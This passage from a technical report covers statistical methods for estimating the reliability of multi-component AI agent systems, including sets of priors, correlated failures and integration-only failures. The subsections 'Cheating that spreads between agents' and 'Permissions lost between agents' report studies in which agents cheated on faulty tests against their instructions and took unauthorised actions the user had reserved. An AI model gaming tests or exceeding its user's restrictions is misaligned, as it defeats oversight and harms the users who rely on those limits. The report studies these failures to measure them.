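| Beta(1.36, 0.10) on each component | 0.918 | 0.837 | 0.834 |
| Uniform on the system | 0.917 | not applicable | 0.833 |

Changing the component priors more than doubles every estimate in the first row. Knowing which component failed changes the estimate by less than two percentage points under either set of component priors.

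The new priors favor highly reliable components, though. Beta(1.36, 0.10) gives a probability of about two thirds that a component is more than 99% reliable, compared with 1% under a uniform prior. Ten components in series must each be very reliable for the system to have an even chance of being more than 50% reliable. Guarro concludes that an assessor cannot claim complete ignorance about the components and the system at the same time.

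It makes sense to set the prior at the level the assessor knows most about. Guarro explains that most of the data for nuclear plants concerned individual components, so analysts built their priors from the bottom up. For rockets, the data on whole launches are better than the data on components. He considers 1% to 10% per mission a defensible range for the failure probability of a typical medium or heavy American government-certified launcher, but finds it much harder to give a range for one of its check valves. Predictions built from component handbooks had underestimated launch failure probabilities, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

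Deriving component priors from a system prior requires further assumptions, because many combinations of component priors produce the same system prior. In their two-component example, Guarro and Yau assume that both components have the same mean failure probability. Analysts have used more elaborate versions for NASA's New Horizons and Mars Science Laboratory launches. If an assessor has real information at both levels, *System reliability assessment with multilevel information using the Bayesian melding method* (Guo, Li and Jin, 2018) shows how to use the system-level prior and data to update the subsystem priors.

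For the purchasing agent, the company could base its prior on the failure rates of its earlier agents in their first months of service. If it has no such record, a single prior for the whole agent is still easier to examine than three separate ones. Whichever level the company starts from, it should calculate the implied prior at the other level and check that its engineers find it believable.

### Reporting a range of priors

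Often an assessor can defend a range of priors but not any particular one. The assessor can then update every prior in the range and report the lowest and highest results. (A later section describes conservative Bayesian inference, which looks for the least favourable prior consistent with a few stated beliefs.)

A range of priors also helps when the data contradict prior expectations. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) gives an example in which an assessor expects a type of component to work with probability 0.75 and gives this belief the weight of eight tests. If 12 of 16 components then work, the posterior mean stays at 0.75. If none of the 16 work, the mean falls to 0.25, but the posterior variance is the same as in the first case. The assessor therefore appears equally confident in both cases, even though the second result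 is very unlikely under the prior.

Walter and colleagues replace the single prior with a set of priors whose means range from 0.7 to 0.8 and whose weights range from one to eight tests. When 12 of 16 components work, the posterior means run from 0.73 to 0.77. When none work, they run from 0.04 to 0.27, a range almost seven times as wide. The data shift the estimate more when the prior has less weight, so a surprising result spreads the posterior means out. This happens only if the set includes different weights.

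The same problem arises with lifetimes. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) considers an assessor who expects components to last nine weeks on average and gives this belief the weight of two observations. Two components then fail, after one week and two weeks. The posterior mean lifetime falls to 6.4 weeks, and the posterior is narrower than the prior. An assessor who had expected seven weeks and seen failures at six and seven would end up with almost the same posterior. If the assessor uses a set of priors instead, two unsurprising failures narrow the range, but the early failures leave it about as wide as before.

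Walter and Coolen point out that a set of priors based on component tests can reveal a conflict between those tests and the running system's results. The purchasing agent's component tests gave a reliability between 0.91 and 0.96, and they carry at most the weight of 400 runs. Suppose the company uses that range for the prior mean of the whole agent and lets the prior's weight vary from 2 to 400 runs. After 51 successes in 60 sandbox runs, the posterior means range from 0.85 to 0.95. With 56 successes, which would agree with the component tests, they would range only from 0.91 to 0.96.

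The wider range is more informative than the single pooled figure of 0.93 because it shows that the answer depends on how far the company trusts its component tests. The range covers only the posterior means, not the uncertainty around each one, so it is not a confidence interval. It also doesn't show which evidence to believe. The range depends on the minimum and maximum weights chosen, so the company should set them before it sees the sandbox results. Walter and colleagues suggest a minimum weight of one or two tests. For the maximum, they note that a weight equal to the planned number of tests will halve the range if the data agree with the prior.

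### Sets of priors for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this idea to language models in HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models). They divide a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Within a domain, every subdomain's success probability is drawn from the same Beta distribution, with mean μ and weight ν. Sharing this distribution partially pools the subdomains, more strongly when ν is large. The method treats domains as independent.

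The assessor does not know μ or ν, so each gets its own prior, μ ~ Beta(a, b) and ν ~ Gamma(c, d). The assessor specifies a range for each of a, b, c and d. In the main experiments, the software tries 160 combinations of these settings for each domain, calculates a posterior for each combination, and reports the outer limits of the results. It combines the subdomains in an average weighted by the operational profile.

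Turning an expert's belief into these settings takes care, because the resulting set of priors can be considerably more pessimistic than the belief. In the team's example, an expert thinks that reliability in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the team translates this into a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But the method allows every combination within those ranges, including a = 8 with b = 4, which has a mean of 0.67, well below the expert's lower limit of 0.8.

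The team tested the method on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using two coding and two reading benchmarks. Changing a and b mostly moved the estimated reliability up or down, while changing c and d mostly changed the width of the range. The team ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first overall and estimates the reliability of all four models at between about 0.80 and 0.87 on a single task. The GPT-4o estimate is doubtful, because calculating it from the team's benchmark scores and task weights gives about 0.68.

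A simulation with a known true reliability of 0.586 better tests what the set of priors adds. With 100 to 1,000 tests in each of four subdomains and the correct operational profile, three methods with a single prior gave median estimates from 0.575 to 0.580. HIP-LLM gave a range of medians from 0.574 to 0.582. Its 90% interval was 0.065 wide, compared with 0.050 to 0.058 for the others. With 1,900 total tests, the choice of prior made little difference.

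The true value was outside HIP-LLM's range of medians but inside the 90% interval. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest the lower end of the median range as a worst-case estimate for cautious decisions, but that range reflects only disagreement among priors, not chance variation in the sample. The lower end of the 90% interval, 0.545, would be a safer choice. They also repeated the simulation with ten times as much data and report that the effect of the priors largely disappeared, as theory predicts. However, two of the three median ranges they report for HIP-LLM lie entirely outside the corresponding 90% intervals. This is impossible, so those figures must contain an error.

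HIP-LLM averages over kinds of task, so its prior mean does not fall to 0.001 as it does when an analyst multiplies ten uniform priors. Independent uniform priors would still not be neutral. The average of ten equally common subdomains would have a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.09, which is a fairly confident belief that the model succeeds about half the time. HIP-LLM weakens this effect by using a shared prior within each domain, which allows the subdomains' success rates to be correlated.

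A company could use HIP-LLM for the purchasing agent's language model but not directly for the whole agent. Retrieval, planning and tool use must all succeed on the same request, and HIP-LLM's average over kinds of task does not describe how failures in these three steps combine. The next section covers an extension of HIP-LLM to systems of several agents.

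## Shared failures and the error in multiplying component reliabilities

The purchasing agent's product of component reliabilities, 0.941, and its pooled estimate, 0.929, both rely on the assumption that the parts fail independently. This is doubtful for AI agents because developers often run several parts of a system on the same language model with different prompts. A request that causes the model to fail in one role may well cause it to fail in another.

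### Which way the error runs

Suppose two components each work on 90% of demands. The table shows their combined reliability in series and as a redundant pair, where either one is enough.

| How the failures overlap | Both fail | Series reliability | Redundant reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never fail together | 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| They fail independently | 1% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| They always fail together | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

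If the components tend to fail together, the independence calculation is too pessimistic for the series system and too optimistic for the redundant one. A single quantity produces both errors. Let R_1 and R_2 be the reliabilities, F_1 and F_2 the failure probabilities, and c the amount by which the true joint failure probability exceeds F_1 · F_2. Then

P(both work) = R_1 · R_2 + c  and  P(both fail) = F_1 · F_2 + c

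The two errors are the same size, but the error for redundant components matters more. If two components in series each have a reliability of 0.99, the system's reliability must lie between 0.98 and 0.99, so multiplying can't go far wrong. A redundant pair of the same components fails on 0.01% of demands if they fail independently and on 1% if they always fail together, a hundred times as often.

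### Why agents fail on the same tasks

Components can fail together even if nothing passes between them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs written by separate teams can fail together because some demands are harder than others.

As before, let F(x) be the chance that an agent fails on demand x, and p the average of F(x) over the operational profile. Suppose two copies of the agent handle the same demand in separate sessions. For a given x, both fail with probability F(x)². Averaging over the profile gives

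P(both fail) = average of F(x)² = p² + variance of F(x)

The excess over independence is exactly the variance in difficulty. It disappears only if the agent is equally likely to fail on every demand. (Eckhardt and Lee's F(x) is the share of programmers whose program would fail on x, but the algebra is the same.)

For example, suppose an agent fails on 1% of routine requests, which make up 90% of its work, and on 41% of unusual ones, so it fails on 5% overall. If failures were independent, two copies would fail together on 0.25% of requests, but they do so on 1.69%. A majority vote among three copies would fail on 3.7% of requests, compared with 0.7% under independence.

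Using a different random seed for each copy doesn't remove this effect. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes making agents reliable by voting, initially assumes that runs of one model with different seeds err independently, though it also considers relaxing that assumption. Separate seeds can make the runs independent on a given task, but all the runs are still more likely to fail on the same hard tasks.

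Different models might fail on different tasks. Software engineers hoped the same would be true of programs written by separate teams. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers each write a version of the same missile-launch program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the research that followed in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They concluded that assessors can't assume independence and must measure the actual dependence, which is hard to do.

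Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They obtained 48 usable programs in three programming languages and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two of the specification's 15 conditions. Agents from different companies wrote programs that computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

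Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 contest problems, after discarding programs that failed basic checks. Voting among three programs delivered 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when all three programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

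Two models can also fail in the same way, which matters when a system compares their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

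### An experiment that varied the shared model

Most of these studies observe the overlap that existing models already have. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) deliberately varied the amount of sharing. They registered their main hypotheses, sample sizes and method of analysis before collecting the data.

In the main experiment, one agent worked on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and then handed over to a second agent. Ordinary code scored each agent as passing or failing, so no AI judge could introduce errors. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second ran on the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3. Each of the three conditions had 6,000 tasks, for 18,000 in all.

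| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Neither failed | Both failed, as a share of tasks with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different company | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first agent fails, divided by its odds of failing when the first succeeds. If the two agents failed independently, the ratio would be 1.

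The same-model row shows both errors. The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both agents would fail on 14.6% of tasks and both would succeed on 38.1%. In fact, both failed on 36.3% and both succeeded on 59.7%, so each prediction was 21.6 percentage points too low. Someone who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the second agent's value as a backup and underestimated the reliability of a system that needed both agents to succeed.

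Pan and colleagues correctly cite this experiment as invalidating the simple multiplication of component reliabilities, but for this two-agent series the product is conservative because it underestimates the system's reliability. With three or more components, positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee an underestimate. The product is guaranteed to be an underestimate if each component's success is positively correlated with the joint success of all the components after it. This follows from a formula that Bhardwaj and colleagues prove.

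Changing the second agent's model reduced the association substantially. Changing the company as well made no reliable difference, which contradicted one of the registered hypotheses. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive than the percentages in the table to differences in ability, doesn't differ clearly between the two conditions. The percentages misleadingly make a different company look worse, because the smaller model from the same company failed on 51% of tasks, often alone, and those solo failures lower the percentage.

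A bad handover from the first agent may have contributed to the second agent's failure, but failures also coincided when Bhardwaj and colleagues tested agents that worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. In one of these arrangements, two agents kept the same model while the researchers changed the model of a third. The association between the two unchanged agents' failures stayed the same, so the changes in association elsewhere probably reflect the switch of model.

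The 90% figure should not be applied to stronger agents, because it comes from small models that failed on more than a third of the tasks. In a secondary run, Grok 4.5 was the first agent and failed on only 1.7% of tasks, while the second agent failed on 5.9%. The second agent also failed on all 33 tasks that Grok failed, but both failed on 29% of the tasks where at least one agent failed. The experiment also used only one substitute model from each company, and a substitute differs in ability as well as identity.

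However, the result for companies fits other evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### What component scores alone can guarantee

An analyst who knows only the separate component reliabilities can still work out the range of possible system reliabilities. The Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds give this range. For m components in series,

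max(0, R_1 + … + R_m − (m − 1)) ≤ R ≤ smallest R_j

The upper bound holds because a series system can't be more reliable than its least reliable component. The system reaches the lower bound when no two components fail on the same demand, because their failure probabilities then add up.

The lower bound on system reliability is often useless because it is zero whenever the average reliability of the m components is at most 1 − 1/m. For example, if four components each have a reliability of 0.75 and their failures never overlap, one of them fails on every demand and the system never works. The upper bound for these components is 0.75, and multiplying their reliabilities, which assumes independence, gives 0.32.

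For the purchasing agent, however, the bounds are informative. Its component scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 give a floor of 0.94 and a ceiling of 0.97, but the sandbox runs gave 0.85, which is below the floor. Allowing for sampling error in all three component scores lowers the floor to about 0.88 at 95% confidence. The sandbox result also has sampling error, but based on the earlier check of the series equation, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a low result.

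Shared failures are therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the purchasing agent's component tests and its sandbox runs. If its three parts tend to fail together, the reliability estimated from the component scores rises above 0.941, which widens the gap. More likely causes are that the component tests and sandbox runs used different requests, that the component tests used the wrong pass criterion, or that some failures arise only when the parts work together, which the next section covers.

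For a redundant system, the same bounds apply to the component failures. The probability that every component fails can be as high as the failure probability of the most reliable component. Without evidence about joint failures, an assessor can't claim that a redundant pair is more reliable than its better component.

### Why a fitted model can become confidently wrong

Analysts often compromise by measuring how often pairs of components fail together and fitting a model of their dependence. A standard choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, in which each task has a hidden difficulty score that affects all components. Each component's total combines this shared score with a separate random disturbance, and the component fails when its total crosses its threshold. The analyst sets the thresholds to match the individual failure rates and the weight of the shared score to match how often pairs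 fail together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show what can go wrong with three components. Each component works on 60% of tasks, and both components in any pair work on 46.5%. The table compares the fitted copula with another distribution that has the same frequencies for single components and pairs.

| Components that work | Gaussian copula | Alternative distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.392 | 0.330 |
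| Exactly two | 0.219 | 0.404 |
| Exactly one | 0.185 | 0 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.265 |

No number of single and pair results can distinguish these two cases. If the alternative is true, a series system's reliability is 0.330, but the fitted model gives 0.392. The same model would underestimate the reliability of a majority vote, giving a 0.611 probability that two or more components work when the true probability is 0.735.

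More data makes the problem worse, because the fitted model's margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n around 0.392, while the true reliability is 0.330. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 200 studies at each of several sample sizes and calculated a lower bound that should have been at or below the true reliability in 95% of them. The bound met that condition in 36% of studies with 250 tasks, 7% with 500 and 1% with 2,000. When the copula was the correct model, the bound worked as intended at every size.

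The alternative distribution is an artificial worst case, but real models show a related problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%, which is below the observed rate's 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

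Test format can also hide joint failures. Chen asked the models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. In multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten questions, according to a panel of AI judges. Some multiple-choice answers will be right by luck, and one lucky answer is enough to keep a question from counting as a joint failure. An agent placing a purchase order has no list of options to guess from, so multiple-choice scores could make a group of agents look more diverse than it will be in service.

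A single correlation figure also doesn't determine how much adding voters helps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 5.5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12 between runs. If the correlation comes from occasional shocks that make every run fail, a vote among very many runs still fails 0.7% of the time. Under other forms of dependence with the same correlation, the vote can fail up to 3.1% of the time.

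### Tightening the bounds with joint records

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a method that uses joint results without assuming how the components depend on each other. Four components have 16 patterns of success and failure. The analyst treats the probabilities of these patterns as unknowns that must be non-negative, add to 1 and match the measured frequencies. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest possible probability that all four work.

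The Fréchet-Hoeffding floor is the answer to this problem when the only measured frequencies are the four individual reliabilities. Also measuring how often each of the six pairs works together rules out many patterns of overlap, and doing the same for the four groups of three rules out more. If the frequencies are exact, the resulting floor is the best possible from these measurements, because some distribution that fits them all has exactly that reliability.

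The researchers applied the method to four agents running the same model on 717 tasks. The table shows the range before allowing for sampling error, then the floor at 95% confidence.

| Frequencies used | Range for all four working | Floor at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single components and pairs | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Single components, pairs and groups of three | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

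Using more of the existing record raised the floor by almost 17 percentage points without any new tests. Both floors are far below the observed figure of 0.533. To allow for sampling error, the method replaces each frequency with a confidence interval, and the program finds the least favourable combination of values, which is very cautious.

All four agents had worked on the same tasks, so the researchers could get a better bound more easily by counting the tasks on which all four succeeded. An ordinary 95% lower confidence bound from that count is about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct count whenever a team has run the complete arrangement. The linear program is useful when a team has tested some components together but never all of them. The number of patterns doubles with each added component, so the linear program suits only systems with a handful of components.

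### Three models reading chemical hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues extend HIP-LLM, the method from the previous section, from single models to systems of several agents. Their example is the chemical-hazard test from the first section, with 270 calls on nine substances. Three models separately read a saved page from the European Chemicals Agency and return the hazard codes listed there. A majority vote then decides each code. An answer counts as correct only if the whole set of codes is right.

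The formula for the system's failure probability is

v + (1 − v) · Φ

Here v is the probability that the voting software fails and Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail. To calculate Φ, the team assumes that a fraction γ of the strongest agent's failure probability comes from a common cause that defeats all three agents. If that agent fails with probability θ_min, the common cause has probability c = γ · θ_min. The rest of each agent's failures are independent, with probability (θ − c)/(1 − c) for an agent whose total failure probability is θ. Then

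Φ = c + (1 − c) · P(at least two independent failures)

The ranges in the table come from a set of priors and do not include sampling error. They are based on the assumption that 80% of future pages list more than one hazard code.

| System | Failed calls | Substances with any failure | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0 of 9 | 0.001 to 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 1 of 9 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
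| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | | | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1 of 9 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The predicted range assumes no common cause and a voter that fails once in 1,000 demands. It overlaps the measured range but is somewhat higher. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, so it protected well against the weakest model, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. If the voter failed on 5% of demands, the predicted range would rise to between 0.083 and 0.108, about the same as for Gemini alone.

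Raising γ from 0 to 1 moved the upper end of the predicted range only from 0.062 to 0.072. Shared failures could still matter, because the formula ties the common cause to the strongest agent, which almost never fails. It has no term for failures that only the two weaker agents share, which are enough to lose the vote. On pages with several codes, Gemini failed on 10% of calls and Qwen on 43%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 4%, but the true figure could be anything from 0% to 10%.

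The voting models never failed together in the test, but the 270 calls provide almost no evidence about whether they share failures. All of Gemini's failures involved one substance, and all of Qwen's involved three others. Seven substances have several codes. If each model's failing substances were drawn at random from those seven, there would be no overlap four times in seven.

Nine substances are also too few to rank the systems. When the team counted failed substances instead of failed calls, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.004–0.335 and the predicted range for the vote widened to 0.048–0.407. The nine were not a random sample, and even if they had been, nine successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 28%.

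A small test can still reveal a failure mode. The vote failed only once, after a server error removed Gemini's answer. Qwen omitted a code that GPT-5-mini reported, and the vote failed because the rule required both remaining models to agree. The formula has no term for a missing answer, so the team would not have found this weakness by calculation.

Larger studies also find that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models, and on a hard benchmark the vote averaged ten percentage points below the group's best member. Mixing models worked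 better when they were similarly accurate, and three different models then beat three samples from the best model by about 2.7 points.

### Recording outcomes on the same tasks

Separate component scores don't show how often components fail on the same task. To measure that, a team has to test the components on the same tasks and record the results for each task. The purchasing agent's developers tested each of its three parts 400 times and found 4, 8 and 12 failures. If they had used the same 400 requests for all three parts, they could count the requests on which at least one part failed. That count could be anywhere from 12 to 24, for a reliability between 0.97 and 0.94. If the parts failed independently, the expected count would be about 23.6.

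This record would matter much more if the company added a second agent to process each request as a check. If each agent failed on 15% of requests and the failures were independent, both would fail on 2.25% of requests. If their failures overlapped as much as those of the two Mistral agents, both would fail on 14.2%, and the second agent would catch very few of the first agent's failures.

The company could check with little extra work whether the overlap is that strong by giving the second agent the 60 sandbox requests. The first agent failed on nine of them. If the second fails independently on 15% of requests, it should fail on one or two of those nine, and the chance that it fails on at least six is below 0.1%. Sixty requests are too few to measure the joint failure rate precisely, but they are enough to detect whether the second agent mostly repeats the first agent's mistakes.

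The log should also contain the two agents' actual orders. If both are wrong in different ways, the mismatch can send the request to a person, but two identical wrong orders will go through. With three or more agents, the company should keep every agent's result on each request, because a table of pairwise correlations can't show how often all of them fail on the same request.

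## Failures that appear only when components are combined

The purchasing agent failed in its sandbox runs more often than its component tests predict, and shared failures don't explain the gap well. Some of the extra failures may be integration-only failures, which cannot occur when components are tested separately. These failures are a problem for any combined estimate because most of the evidence comes from component tests.

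### When component results apply to the whole system

Staged testing assumes that each stage can build on the results of the one before. According to Richard and colleagues, this requires that a component behave inside the system much as it did in its own test, and that engineers be able to work out the system's behaviour from the components and their specified interactions.

Both conditions are plausible for conventional software because engineers fix the interface between two components in advance. A payment module takes an amount, a currency and an account number, so a tester can supply all three. The interface between two agents is whatever text the first agent writes for the second. The second agent may therefore receive inputs unlike any in its test, and the tester has no specification for predicting them.

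Richard and colleagues reached this view by screening 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They extracted 240 test practices, examined each for assumptions about the system under test, and identified eight. One is composability, which the two conditions above describe. They conclude from how agents work that agents weaken all eight assumptions, but they did not test this.

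They also describe four ways a system can fail even if its components did well in their own tests. The examples in the table are invented.

| Pathway | How the failure arises | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The system does something that nobody can trace to one component | Planning repeats a slow search, the repeats slow it further, and the request times out |
| Joint inconsistency | Valid outputs contradict each other | Retrieval gives a price per box, and planning orders a number of single items |
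| Propagation | An error gains authority as it passes along the chain | Planning guesses a delivery date, and the order form presents it as the supplier's promise |
| Configuration | The way the components are connected changes the result | The agent checks the spending limit before it adds tax |

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can change a great deal when it sees other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. They also told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete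 the task.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then placed the same model in teams with a shared file of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An estimate based on solo tests would have understated cheating in these teams by a factor of more than ten.

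Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheating agents on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents limited the share to 12%.

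These rates don't transfer to other systems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

The results show that the first condition can fail badly, though a better component test could have exposed much of the problem. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and did not see that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In many of the other experiments, an agent saw a planted record and had no live teammates. A tester can do the same once somebody has worked out which input to imitate.

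### Permissions lost between agents

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a user's restrictions still hold when agents delegate work to one another. Its benchmark has 600 office tasks, each with work to complete and actions the user has reserved. In one, the agents check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue a payment until the user approves. They have the tools to prepare the batch and to issue payments. Nobody attacks the system or asks for anything improper.

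The team compared a single agent with networks of equals and with hierarchies in which supervisors divide the task and workers carry it out. The table shows averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Eight equal agents | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
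| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The deepest hierarchy completed the most tasks but also broke the user's restrictions most often, so a company that looked only at completed tasks would choose it. Depth may not be the direct cause, because deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more tool calls. Agents usually lost the restriction at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was. The model also matters, since unauthorised actions never exceeded 1.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol in every role.

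The clearest failure of composition in the study came from a team that mixed two models. Teams with two levels of supervisors took unauthorised actions on 1.5% of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, on 7.7% when the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did, and on 32.0% when Sol led and Nano carried out the work. An assessor who expected the mixed team's rate to fall between those of the two uniform teams would have greatly underestimated it.

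Xu and colleagues explain this by comparing what the lead agent passed on with what the workers did. Sol often weakened or dropped the user's restriction when it restated a task. Workers running Sol usually held back anyway, but workers running Nano went ahead. Neither uniform team would have revealed the danger, because Nano rarely lost the restriction when it led and Sol rarely acted on the loss when it worked. (Fixed rules identified the unauthorised actions, but a language model judged whether the restriction had been lost, so the explanation is less certain than the rates.)

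### Choosing the best components

The way components are combined can also cancel the benefit of choosing good ones. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases. They divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease. They scored eight models on each step using half of the cases, built a system from the best model for each step, and tested it on the other half. It diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly. One of the other multi-agent systems, whose models were not selected this way, diagnosed 77.4% correctly.

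Poor integration is only part of the explanation. The team chose the test-ordering model by how many recommended kinds of test it covered per test ordered. Across all the systems, that score barely correlated with diagnostic accuracy. As in the earlier retrieval example, the component scored well on something the rest of the system did not need. The models are also old, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence about current systems.

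Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for such problems in transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks. With six expert annotators, they developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. An often-quoted figure from this work is that about 37% of failures involve misalignment between agents. That is a share of failures, so it doesn't give the probability that a run will fail this way. The categories also don't match the definition of an integration-only failure, because an agent that ignores its instructions might also do so in a component test.

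### Effects smaller than the noise

The effect of combining components is hard to measure because results vary between runs. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two versions of a customer-service agent on 100 retail tasks. One version could receive warnings about earlier failures, but there were none on the first attempt, so the two versions were effectively the same. Their success rates still differed by 10 percentage points in one set of runs and by 0 in another. Across both sets, the difference was 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12.

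A single set of runs can be misleading. A third version beat one of the others by 18 points on the first attempt, a statistically significant result, but trailed it by 3 points when the researchers repeated the test.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ten published effects of multi-agent designs with these figures and found that seven were smaller than 12 points. Richard and colleagues cite this as evidence that most such effects are below the noise threshold, but the comparison does not support so strong a claim. The noise estimate comes mainly from one model on one set of tasks, and a smaller trial on airline tasks found differences near zero. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call their comparison illustrative and accept that any of the seven effects may be real. Their sample-size calculation is more widely useful. Detecting a ten-point difference at a success rate near 50% would take about 249 tasks,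 each run under both designs, and detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,000.

Runs from the same session may also resemble each other. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, one configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another. If the purchasing agent's 60 sandbox runs all took place on one afternoon, they may provide less evidence than 60 independent runs.

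### Adding integration-only failures to the model

The pooled estimate of about 0.93 came from a model in which the agent succeeds whenever its three components do. To relax that assumption, the analyst can add one more parameter:

R = R_1 · R_2 · R_3 · (1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that a run fails when retrieval, planning and tool use all do what their own tests required. (It is unrelated to the phase factor δ in the Stryker analysis.) The component success rates multiply to 0.941, and the agent succeeded in 85% of sandbox runs, so 1 − δ is 0.85/0.941, or 0.903, and δ is about 0.10. Even if the component reliabilities were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for δ from the 60 runs would range from about 0.01 to 0.22.

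The likelihood shows where this information comes from. It is the product of the component terms

R_1^396 (1 − R_1)^4 · R_2^392 (1 − R_2)^8 · R_3^388 (1 − R_3)^12

and the sandbox terms

[R_1R_2R_3(1 − δ)]^51 · [1 − R_1R_2R_3(1 − δ)]^9

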